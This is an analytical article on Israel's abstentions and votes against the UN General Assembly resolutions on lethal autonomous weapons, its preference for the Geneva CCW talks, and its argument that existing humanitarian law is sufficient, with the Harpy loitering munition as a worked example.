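# Israel's votes on UN autonomous weapons resolutions and its opposition to a treaty

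## The resolutions, the two forums and how Israel voted

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United Nations General Assembly adopted resolutions on such weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each by a very large majority. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted against in 2025.

Human choice stops earlier with autonomous weapons than with older ones. A soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank has picked that tank. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may limit where and for how long it operates, but its sensors and software match an object to a type of target and trigger the attack. People still design, program and deploy the weapon, but it attacks without what The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* calls "separate human authorization for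 each attack". Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, the term in use since the talks began in Geneva.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to all others. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Many states want a more specific legally binding instrument, either a treaty or a protocol to an existing one, that would require a certain degree of human judgement over a weapon's use. Delegates call this human control. A common proposal, the two-tier approach, would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

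### A majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Its resolutions carry political weight and can request a report from the Secretary-General or convene meetings, but a resolution of this kind does not legally bind the states it addresses. Israel could therefore have voted for all three resolutions without accepting any new rule about its weapons. A treaty binds the states that join it, but Israel could stay outside one that others negotiated, as it has with the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

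Each text goes through two votes. On autonomous weapons, a group of states led by Austria submits a draft in October to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. The committee, which includes every member state, votes in early November, and the full Assembly votes in December. Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text. Delegations can also record their reasons in a short statement called an explanation of vote. A text passes if more states vote yes than no, and abstentions are not counted.

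The Geneva forum works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states in 2026, whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its members discuss LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which Brazil chaired in 2022 and 2023. Brazil's delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the GGE operates in practice as an open-ended working group, in which observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations take an active part (verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023).

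The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects. The group still produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 Japan's delegate credited it with a consensus that states must not use LAWS incapable of complying with IHL. That is a modest result, since using such weapons was already unlawful.

A small minority has much more power in the GGE than in the General Assembly. In December 2025 the full Assembly passed the resolution by 164 votes to six, with Israel among the six. In the GGE, a formal objection from any one member, including Israel, stops a text. An Assembly majority can also adopt treaty texts as well as make recommendations. It adopted the text of the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after negotiations under a consensus rule had failed, and ten years later Cuba's delegate was still complaining to the First Committee of "a premature vote".

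### Abstaining, voting against and opposing a treaty

An abstention is a recorded vote neither for nor against a text. None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, so neither abstaining nor voting against them amounts to a position on a treaty.

Delegates' statements on 1 November 2023, when the First Committee first voted on autonomous weapons, show that a state's vote was only loosely related to its position on a treaty. The United States voted in favour but said it was not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument. Pakistan also voted in favour and wanted the GGE to develop a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations. China abstained but supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on definitions and other basics. Russia voted against the draft and opposed any legally binding instrument.

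States' views about the right forum do not predict their votes either. Australia, India and Israel all told the committee that the subject belonged in the CCW and warned against a parallel process, but Australia voted for the draft, India voted against it and Israel abstained. Israel's position on a treaty therefore has to be judged from its delegates' statements, because its votes show only how far it was willing to go in resisting a particular text.

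### The voting record

Each count in the table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The "L" numbers are the UN's labels for the drafts.

| Text | First Committee | Israel's vote | Full Assembly | Israel's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 (draft L.56) | 164–5–8, 1 November 2023 | Abstained | 152–4–11, 22 December 2023 | Abstained |
| Resolution 79/62 (draft L.77) | 161–3–13, 5 November 2024 | Tally only | 166–3–15, 2 December 2024 | Abstained |
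| Resolution 80/57 (draft L.41) | 156–5–8, 6 November 2025 | **Against** | 164–6–7, 1 December 2025 | **Against** |
| 2026 text | 163 in favour (campaign figure) | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The totals for the two bodies differ partly because delegations miss meetings. In 2024, the total rose from 161 to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. A higher total in December is therefore weak evidence that any state changed its position.

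The Assembly asked for fairly little in the first resolution. It stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges and concerns that autonomous weapons raise, a phrase the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots highlighted in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). It also asked the Secretary-General to collect member states' views and report at the following year's session.

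Before voting on that draft as a whole, the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, seven from the preamble and four from the operative part. Israel abstained on all eleven and on the full draft. Only Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye did the same. Niger also abstained on all eleven paragraphs but voted against the full draft, while China voted for one of the preambular paragraphs.

Other states used the paragraph votes to mark particular objections. South Africa abstained on the request for the Secretary-General's report, citing its cost and the work already under way in Geneva, but voted for the resolution. Russia voted against four paragraphs and abstained on seven. Israel abstained on all eleven, so its votes do not show which passages it objected to most. It abstained even on the five paragraphs that no state voted against, including the first operative paragraph, which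 the committee kept by 154 votes to none.

It was not unusual for Israel to abstain on a weapons resolution. At the same meeting it abstained on the resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munitions conventions, though it voted in favour of the one on the Arms Trade Treaty.

In 2024 the Assembly went further and mandated talks in New York that would include all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Israel had warned a year earlier about this kind of meeting outside the CCW, but it abstained rather than voting against. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists it among fifteen abstaining states, a rather different group from the year before. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had all voted for the first draft in committee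 but now abstained. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the United States again voted in favour.

### The change in 2025

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations in May 2025. The resolution that followed did not provide for another round. The Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without specifying where or how. It also called on CCW members to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument" that the GGE was developing in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations". The preamble noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument on the two-tier model, but the Assembly did not start negotiations on one. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the text "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not reflect the majority's wish for urgent negotiations.

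Israel voted against resolution 80/57 in the First Committee and again in the full General Assembly. The five states against it in committee were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December, Burundi, which had abstained in committee, also voted against it. The UN press account, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), lists Israel among the six states opposed. Descriptions of Israel as merely abstaining on these resolutions are therefore out of date.

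In committee, Israel voted against operative paragraph 3, which the committee kept by 135 votes to 5 with 13 abstentions, but only abstained on paragraphs 1 and 4. Belarus, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against paragraph 4. The official list identifies these paragraphs only by number. Paragraph 3 was also contentious among states that voted for the resolution as a whole. Eight of them, including India, Japan and the Republic of Korea, abstained on it.

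The forum argument alone does not explain well why Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. It abstained on the resolution that set up talks in New York, then opposed the one that dropped those talks and focused mainly on Geneva. The later resolution's mention of an instrument and future negotiations may have mattered more, since Israel regards existing law as sufficient, but that is an inference from the text. The United States also changed its vote that year, from in favour to against. The timing suggests a possible link, but the two delegations did not vote identically on the paragraphs, and a shared vote does not show that one followed the other.

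The roll calls show that Israel's vote changed, but not why. In *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists Israel among the delegations that explained their votes on L.41.

Israel's votes in the full Assembly on the same day suggest that it resists UN texts on military AI more widely. It was one of five states that voted against a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, which provided for informal exchanges in Geneva and had the support of 167 states. Israel also voted against a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons. That vote is weaker evidence of a distinctive Israeli position, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted against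 the resolution and 44 states abstained.

Not every state moved in Israel's direction. India voted against the first draft in committee, abstained in the full Assembly in 2024 and supported the 2025 draft in committee. The United Arab Emirates abstained in the first committee vote and supported the two later resolutions. Türkiye's delegate had argued in 2023 that existing law would be sufficient, but in December 2025 Türkiye was still abstaining rather than voting against.

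The available figure for the 2026 text comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is probably the First Committee's count, as in the campaign's headlines for the three previous years. Whether Israel voted against again or went back to abstaining is unconfirmed, as is any vote by the full Assembly. In Geneva, CCW members agreed in November 2026 to develop rules by 2028, without a firm commitment to make them binding, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

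### The explanation of vote of November 2023

Israel explained its first abstention on 1 November 2023, shortly after the committee voted. Its delegate, Sharoni, argued that the CCW should remain the main forum, that no parallel forum should undermine it, and that the discussion should be limited to *lethal* autonomous weapons systems. Sharoni also argued that existing IHL is a sufficient legal framework for any future use of these systems, and that states should proceed "in a prudent and measured manner" because their understanding of the technology can shift.

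Sharoni did not mention a treaty. The American and Australian delegates said that day that it was too early to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and the Russian delegate rejected one. Israel's opposition to new law has to be inferred from the claim that existing law is enough, and perhaps from the call for prudence.

Sharoni praised the progress the GGE had made that year under its Brazilian chair, Ambassador Damico, and called for further in-depth discussion that "could lead to tangible consensual outcomes". Sharoni also mentioned both the "opportunities" and the challenges that the technology presents. More than half of Sharoni's remarks on autonomous weapons concerned the CCW and why the discussion should stay there.

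## Whether the matter belongs only in the Geneva weapons convention

In 2023, Israel's delegate warned against a parallel forum and argued that CCW members can balance military and humanitarian considerations, so their agreements have "the greatest practical effects on the ground". In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Israel added that the CCW brings together military, legal and technical experts. It also extended its warning to any "different initiatives aimed at crafting policy measures" on LAWS outside the CCW, saying they risk "not only duplication but fragmentation of approaches".

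### Balance, expertise and membership

Israel values the CCW as an "IHL-focused forum", but supporters of the resolutions think the focus on international humanitarian law (IHL) is too narrow. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the First Committee that General Assembly talks would let states also consider ethics, human rights law, international criminal law and uses outside armed conflict. Human Rights Watch (2024), a cofounder of that campaign, added proliferation, arms races and a lower threshold for conflict to this list.

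Israel could reply, as Poland's delegate did in 2023, that other forums do not address the balance between humanitarian aspects and military necessity. This concern is reasonable if diplomats in New York would give military needs too little weight. It is a reason to leave rules on battlefield use to the CCW, but hardly a reason to avoid discussing other uses, such as policing, elsewhere. Israel's claim that existing law is sufficient covers only use "in the context of armed conflicts".

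Few delegations dispute that the CCW has the experts. The GGE's mandate calls for legal, military and technological expertise, as its chair explained in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But governments can send the same people to New York. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed the consultations there on 12 May 2025, and Israel was among the delegations that spoke afterwards, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). However, the Assembly had provided for only two days of talks in New York, while the GGE had a three-year mandate.

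Membership is a harder problem for Israel's argument, because some 65 UN members have not joined the CCW. Argentina and Indonesia both welcomed the first resolution partly because it brought in states outside the convention. Observers take part in the GGE, and Israel cites the "wide participation of States, civil society and experts" in its submission as evidence of inclusivity. This answers only part of the objection, since observers can give their views but have no say in the decision, where only CCW members can block a text.

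### What consensus protects

Israel presents consensus as part of what makes the GGE inclusive, because every member has to be able to accept the result. Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the lack of a substantive outcome since talks began in May 2014. It names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly used the rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. Egypt's delegate made a similar complaint in 2023 without naming any states, blaming the "misguided belief by some States" that they could keep absolute dominance in the field.

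The group has achieved more than the phrase "no substantive outcome" suggests. Brazil's delegate said in 2023 that members had agreed by consensus on a framework combining prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots reported that by September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to use the group's draft, the "rolling text", as the basis for negotiations. Progress has still been slow. CCW members had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not.

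Defenders of consensus reply that a treaty without the main military powers may not bind the states that matter. Russia's delegate argued in 2023 that all the key states researching these weapons take part in the GGE. They are all members of the General Assembly too, but other states can outvote them there, which the consensus rule in Geneva prevents. Consensus secures their consent to any text that emerges, but it risks producing a weak text or none. Whether it is worth that risk depends on whether these states would ever accept more than existing law, and a government that considers existing law sufficient has little reason to do so.

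Majority voting has not removed their influence either. Human Rights Watch says the 2024 resolution lacks a negotiating mandate because a few states, notably the United States, opposed one. Stop Killer Robots also complained that a small number of "highly-militarised states" had got the text narrowed, and concluded that the subject needs a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The sponsors had the votes to pass a stronger text over those objections, but they apparently preferred wider support.

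Israel can stay outside a treaty even without its veto in Geneva. The veto matters because it prevents other CCW members from using the convention to set a standard by which they could then judge Israel's weapons.

Israel has also accepted a forum open to all UN member states when the forum worked by consensus. In remarks on the final report of a UN working group on cybersecurity, Israel (2025) praised consensus as "the cornerstone of our work". Cuba's delegate had said in 2023 that all member states took part in that group on an equal footing. This suggests that Israel cares more about the decision rule than about the CCW's membership or its experts, though cybersecurity had no equivalent of the CCW for Israel to protect.

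### Duplication and fragmentation

Duplication and fragmentation are separate risks, and reducing one can increase the other. Delegates in New York waste time if they repeat the Geneva discussion, but if they take up new subjects, they may end up approaching the same weapons differently from Geneva.

The sponsors tried to guard against both. In resolution 78/241 the UN General Assembly called for action "in particular through" the GGE. In 2024 it required the New York consultations to be in "full complementarity" with the group's mandate, but also invited states to discuss matters the group had not covered in detail. Türkiye's delegate had welcomed similar reassurances in the 2023 draft but still saw "a risk of creating a parallel and competing process". China's delegate expected new discussions in the Assembly to harm the existing ones. Brazil thought the group might benefit from the views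 of a wider audience.

The May 2025 consultations provide a little evidence on the complaints about duplication and fragmentation. Russia's delegate later said that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions there, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia opposed the process, and 96 states attended, so "limited" is debatable. If the description is fair, it supports the complaint about duplication but weakens the one about fragmentation, since states repeating known positions are not building a rival approach. The talks also did no visible damage to the GGE, as the 42 states made their offer to negotiate in Geneva four months later. But a two-day meeting is a poor guide to what a standing forum or a treaty negotiation in New York would do.

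### The same preference, different votes

Ten delegations that explained their votes on the 2023 draft favoured the CCW as the forum. The UN General Assembly's record of the meeting shows that they split three ways.

| State | Vote | On the forum | Other reservations about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | CCW "uniquely appropriate"; no parallel process | Some aspects needed refining |
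| Australia | For | CCW most appropriate; no harmful parallel processes | Some changes would have helped |
| Japan | For | GGE most appropriate for making rules | None stated |
| South Korea | For | GGE the "central and unique forum" | Wanted benefits and risks balanced |
| Poland | For | CCW most appropriate; other forums less fit | None stated |
| China | Abstained | CCW the proper venue | Overlooked the term "lethal" |
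| Israel | Abstained | CCW the most suitable forum | Wanted the focus kept on *lethal* systems |
| Türkiye | Abstained | CCW the right forum | Used terms other than LAWS |
| India | Against | CCW appropriate; parallel processes duplicate work | Went beyond "lethal" systems |
| Russia | Against | GGE the "only and best forum" | One-sided focus on risks |

A preference for the CCW therefore cannot by itself explain an abstention. The delegations also disagreed about what the resolution would lead to. Australia and Japan expected the Secretary-General's report to contribute to the GGE's work, and Poland was satisfied that the wording tied the subject to the group. Russia thought the sponsors meant to undermine the group. Israel asked states not to create a parallel forum but did not accuse the sponsors of doing so, and an abstention fits that middle position.

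States' objections to the draft's terminology match their votes more closely than their objections to the forum do. China, India, Israel and Türkiye all objected that the text strayed from the agreed term, and none of them voted for it. None of the five supporters in the table raised this objection. Iran, which also abstained, complained that the draft left "lethal autonomous weapons" undefined. This comparison covers only the states that chose to speak, and a delegation may list objections that had little to do with its government's decision.

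The votes on individual paragraphs further weaken the explanation that Israel objected to the forum. South Africa withheld its support only from the request for a report, but Israel abstained even on the first operative paragraph, in which the Assembly named the GGE as the main channel for the work. The choice of forum could not account for that abstention. Israel's reluctance could be due to the paragraph's reference to "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal", or to its description of the need to act as urgent.

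The forum argument is stronger as a prediction, since anyone who feared in 2023 that a report would lead to meetings in New York was right within a year. Poland switched to abstaining in 2024, as a state might if it considered other forums less suitable. But the argument doesn't easily explain why India softened its opposition that same year, or why Poland abstained again in December 2025, after the Assembly had dropped the meetings.

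### What remains after resolution 80/57

In 2025 the UN General Assembly largely gave Israel the forum it had asked for. It left work on the instrument to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and urged more states to join the convention. Resolution 80/57 still contains two elements of a parallel process. Paragraph 1 gives open-ended encouragement to further exchanges, and paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

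Yet Israel only abstained on those two paragraphs in committee. The one it voted against was paragraph 3, the request that CCW members complete the GGE's work with a view to negotiations. If a rival forum had been Israel's main concern, one would expect the reverse.

Israel could still make a narrower procedural argument. Its 2024 submission stressed that the GGE was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the Assembly arguably put outside pressure on a body that works by consensus when it linked those elements to future negotiations. But that would be a complaint about a majority steering the Geneva talks, and moving the subject back to Geneva would not resolve it.

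### Landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a conventional weapon, concluding the convention on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and the one on cluster munitions in 2008. Israel abstained on the 2023 resolutions supporting these conventions, and its delegate did not explain the abstentions. The committee adopted the landmine text by 161 votes to one, with 16 abstentions, and the cluster munitions text by 139 votes to one, with 35 abstentions.

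Cluster munitions are the closer precedent for Israel's warning. CCW members were working on their own protocol when other states began separate negotiations, later called the Oslo process. Brazil's delegate said in 2023 that his country had stayed out of those negotiations because a parallel process was inconsistent with strengthening the CCW. CCW members never adopted their protocol. The separate treaty may have weakened the case for it, but a single objection could have blocked it anyway.

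Egypt, Iran and Pakistan, which also opposed the treaties, had a different complaint, that states had negotiated one or both of them outside the United Nations. An Assembly process would largely meet that objection. Egypt and Pakistan later voted for the autonomous weapons resolution, and Egypt's delegate called the UN the most inclusive and effective platform for new rules.

The evidence on states that stayed out of the treaties comes mainly from their own delegates, and it concerns exports more than use. Singapore extended its moratorium on landmine exports to all anti-personnel mines in February 1998, two months after the ban treaty opened for signature, and stopped exporting cluster munitions in November 2008. South Korea has suspended landmine exports since 1997. In 2008 its defence ministry also limited future purchases of cluster munitions to models that deactivate themselves and fail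 less than 1 per cent of the time. The timing suggests that the treaties influenced governments that would not sign them, but it does not prove this, because some moratoriums came first. Egypt dates its landmine moratorium to the 1980s, and Singapore's first, narrower one came in May 1996, before the ban treaty existed.

India's account supports Israel's claim about practical effect. India has not joined the landmine ban, but it belongs to the CCW's amended protocol on mines. Its delegate said that under this protocol India had stopped producing non-detectable mines and made its existing anti-personnel mines detectable. A modest rule thus changed the arsenal of a state outside the stronger treaty. But the protocol left India free to keep and use mines, and 161 states supported the resolution on a treaty that bans them outright.

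Neither the landmine convention nor the cluster munitions convention ended use of these weapons by states outside it. Cuba and Pakistan told the committee that they still needed landmines for their defence. Support has also slipped. In 2025 the committee's landmine resolution received 154 votes in favour and 23 abstentions, and its cluster munitions resolution received 131 votes in favour and 41 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. By then, the United Nations had noted reports that several countries intended to leave the landmine convention.

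Export restraint was the clearest change among the states that stayed out, but it would also be harder to reproduce for autonomous weapons. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but whether a drone selects its own targets may depend on its software. Türkiye's delegate pointed out that the underlying technologies, such as sensors and computer vision, also have civilian uses.

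## Whether existing humanitarian law is enough

Israel considers existing international humanitarian law (IHL) sufficient, so it would resist new rules even if every state agreed to keep the subject in Geneva. It gave its legal reasons in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, and its delegates defended them in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2025 and 2026.

### Israel's legal case

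Israel holds that international humanitarian law (IHL) "fully applies" to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and is sufficient for any future use of them in armed conflict. It adds that an army can use such weapons to uphold the law, but gives no example. Russia's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that these weapons can reduce the likelihood of error. The UN General Assembly accepted a weaker version of this claim in resolution 78/241, recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances". The point is reasonable, but it does little to show that existing law is sufficient, because a weapon that can spare civilians may still need rules to ensure that it does.

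Israel also argues that nobody can judge a weapon's legality from its capabilities without also knowing where and how an army means to use it and what people contribute to the process. Some weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, but many are lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Israel therefore wants states to consider separately whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular use of it would be unlawful.

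Israel says that control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability are not primary rules of international humanitarian law, though some of them matter in other fields, such as international criminal law. A primary rule tells armies directly what they must or must not do, such as the ban on attacking civilians. On this view, an unreliable weapon may lead a commander to break the rule of distinction, but its unreliability is not a separate violation. Israel also says that no rule of international law requires human control, which is "not an end in and of itself" but may help an army meet its legal obligations.

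### Applicable, sufficient, and better left alone

Israel argues that IHL applies to these weapons, that it is sufficient, and that new rules would do harm. Each of these claims needs separate support.

Hardly any state disputes that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. Russia and Türkiye, which oppose a treaty, both said in 2023 that it does. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the Group of Governmental Experts' December draft, allows lethal autonomous weapons systems to be used only in accordance with IHL.

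Whether IHL is sufficient is much more contentious, even among states that were in no hurry to negotiate a treaty. IHL can apply to a weapon without making clear what commanders must do. The American and Australian delegates argued in 2023 that states first had to clarify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

The claim about harm matters because a treaty that only repeated existing law would place little new burden on Israel. In 2024 Israel said that prohibitions built on concepts such as control would be "problematic on many legal and practical levels", but it did not list the problems. Its delegate was more specific at the GGE's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate objected to the phrase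 "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous supervision of a weapon in operation. The delegate also warned that requiring a person to carry out or authorise modifications to a system could apply to lawful updates made within preset limits.

Singapore's delegate gave a better practical example when objecting to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, so a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while it operates. Norway's delegate replied that the proposal did not mean constant direct control. It meant that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system then.

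This exchange suggests that much of the harm Israel fears depends on how a new rule is worded. States could expressly allow indirect control, as Norway proposed. Israel's argument is a good reason to reject some drafts, but a weaker one for rejecting every new rule.

### Whether IHL already requires human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, agrees with Israel that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. But it told the same session that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC says this is not a new standard, because existing rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

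Israel and the ICRC therefore both accept that a commander may set limits in advance and leave the weapon to operate within them. They disagree about how far someone must assess each attack. The chair's draft allowed indirect control if people "determine", from the anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Israel wanted to remove that condition. Its delegate said that IHL does not require human determination, and that the text should concern the lawful outcome rather than the process for reaching it.

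The British delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to judge expected effects and military advantage. Norway's delegate added that the article also requires constant care, so a judgement made before a weapon is activated is not always enough. Israel has not joined the protocol, which weakens the argument against Israel except where customary law imposes the same duties.

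Israel's position is hard to defend in its broadest form. People and states, not machines, have the duty to weigh the civilian harm expected from an attack against the anticipated military advantage. Israel can reply that planners may do this before launch, but that raises the question of how early they may do it and how general their judgement may be. Pakistan's delegate feared that a state could satisfy the draft by deciding in good faith that a system would comply, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the system afterwards.

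Israel eventually proposed its own wording, which said that "control and human judgment" are needed to uphold compliance with IHL. This is closer to its critics' position than the 2024 submission appears to be, though it still treats control as a means of complying with IHL, not as a separate requirement. Israel also wanted the list of practical measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration, to apply only "where appropriate". The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of these measures, though the details can vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or operating time, so states would keep considerable freedom even if the list were mandatory.

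### Unpredictable effects, responsibility and different readings

A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. Israel can answer that existing law already forbids the attack in that case. That answer is adequate for a wholly unpredictable weapon, but most real weapons will be partly predictable, and IHL does not set a limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable. Singapore's delegate noted that the law requires reasonable foresight, not perfect prediction. The ICRC would prohibit the systems that are hardest to control and restrict the others, so that less depends on each commander's estimate of what a weapon will do.

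The objection about responsibility concerns who is held accountable after an unlawful strike. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama's delegate likewise said that states need the concept of human control to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. Israel treats responsibility as a matter for other branches of law. This answer is fairly good for states, which are responsible for what their armed forces do even when a machine selects the target. The answer is weaker for individuals, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and someone who launched the weapon in good faith may have had neither.

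The same problem arises with accidents involving older weapons, so it does not by itself prove that there is a new gap. But a treaty could reduce the problem by prohibiting the launch of a weapon without the means to limit its effects. Prosecutors or other states could then examine the earlier decision to launch. Israel accepts much of the underlying practice but objects to turning such practices into separate legal obligations. In a 2025 submission on military AI, it included accountability within "a responsible chain of human command and control" among commonly shared principles.

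Israel's argument is weakest on the need for rules that all states interpret the same way. Türkiye's delegate said in 2023 that existing law would be sufficient, but also that LAWS without meaningful human control conflict with IHL. Israel says IHL contains no requirement of human control. Both governments consider existing law sufficient, but they disagree about whether it requires human control, which is the central question in the debate.

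New text will help only if it settles such disagreements. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft prohibitions largely repeated existing international humanitarian law. It asked for more specific prohibitions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

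Some objections to autonomous weapons concern human dignity and ethics, which go beyond IHL. Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint statement on these weapons in October 2023 (Peys 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Panama's delegate later said both had warned against crossing a moral red line. Egypt's delegate argued in 2023 that even an algorithm able to determine what is legal could never determine what is ethical. Israel's submission addresses what the law requires, not whether the law permits too much, so it leaves this objection unanswered even if Israel is right that IHL covers every use of these weapons in war.

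### Harpy over an empty area and near an airport

Israel's Harpy is a useful test of these arguments. It is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that searches for a target and destroys it by crashing into it. In the brochure *HARPY* (2025), its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" and says it searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars.

A crew launches Harpy from a canister on land or at sea, and needs no prior intelligence on the target's location, according to IAI's product page. Harpy can stay over the battlefield for hours, searching for radar emissions. When it detects a radar, it follows the signal and destroys the radar, according to the military equipment site Deagel. People choose the mission and the type of target, but the weapon finds the particular radar. Such a weapon can technically include a human role. The later Mini Harpy combines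 radar homing with camera guidance that keeps a person involved, Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

IAI does not explain in the brochure or on the product page how Harpy distinguishes an air-defence radar from a civilian one. That may not matter much if an army has good intelligence that the only radars in the area belong to enemy missile batteries and that no civilians live nearby. Any radar Harpy finds there is then very likely to be a lawful target, and the expected civilian harm is low.

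Near a civilian airport, the same weapon could detect an air traffic control radar. Destroying the radar would be an attack on a civilian object and could endanger aircraft in flight. The launch would probably be unlawful unless the army could reliably keep Harpy away from that radar, through the weapon's settings or a restricted search area.

Israel's context test produces a sensible result in both cases, whereas a blanket ban on Harpy would treat them the same. But applying the test requires knowing how reliably the seeker distinguishes between signals and how well the crew can confine the search. Applying the primary rules to Harpy therefore depends on predictability and control, even though these may not be primary rules themselves.

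A two-tier treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, so it would not necessarily ban Harpy. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit systems that target humans directly, but Harpy targets radars. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", which are objects that are military in themselves rather than civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use. The table shows how existing IHL and the ICRC's proposals would apply to four hypothetical targets.

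| Radar | Existing IHL, with Israel's context test | What the ICRC's proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy air-defence radar in an empty area | Probably a lawful attack | Limits on area and duration; attack still possible |
| Enemy air-defence radar beside an airport | Lawful target, but risk to civilians may rule out the attack | Same limits; target type still permitted |
| Airport radar with only civilian use | Unlawful target | Stricter limits to keep Harpy from reaching it |
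| Airport radar that the enemy air force also uses | May be a lawful target, subject to proportionality | No autonomous attack, because the radar is military only by use |

The fourth case shows most clearly that the treaty could change the law. A commander might lawfully send Harpy against the shared radar under existing rules, but the ICRC's proposal would require a person to select the radar and attack it with another kind of weapon. The ICRC argues that an object's use can change, so a system that finds its target later is more likely to strike something that has become civilian again. The proposal would also leave an army without an autonomous option against some lawful targets.

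Conditions can also change after launch. An area may be empty when Harpy takes off, but an enemy crew may move its radar next to an airport terminal while the weapon is still searching. Norway's wording would require people to be able to act on a new assessment where the law demands one, while Israel would give more weight to planning before launch. If Harpy's crew cannot recall it, their original judgement has to remain valid for the whole flight, which is easier to justify for twenty minutes over a desert than for several hours near a city.

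### The dispute over "lethal"

Harpy attacks equipment, but it could also kill the equipment's operators. States disagree about whether rules for "lethal" systems should cover weapons that damage objects or injure people without killing them.

Israel has defended the word "lethal" since at least 2023, when it told the First Committee that dropping it would broaden the debate, overcomplicate it and slow progress. It gave its fullest explanation on 3 March 2025. According to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, its delegate said that including non-lethal force could bring in subjects such as law enforcement, which are outside the mandate and expertise of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The delegate was also wary of defining lethality, because states disagreed about its meaning and trying to define it could move the group away from consensus.

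At the same meeting, the ICRC and Sierra Leone argued that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects objects too. They and Stop Killer Robots preferred to delete the word "lethal". As a compromise, the ICRC proposed that the word should cover the ability to injure or kill people, or to damage, destroy or neutralise objects. Colombia and Peru were ready to accept the word with that definition.

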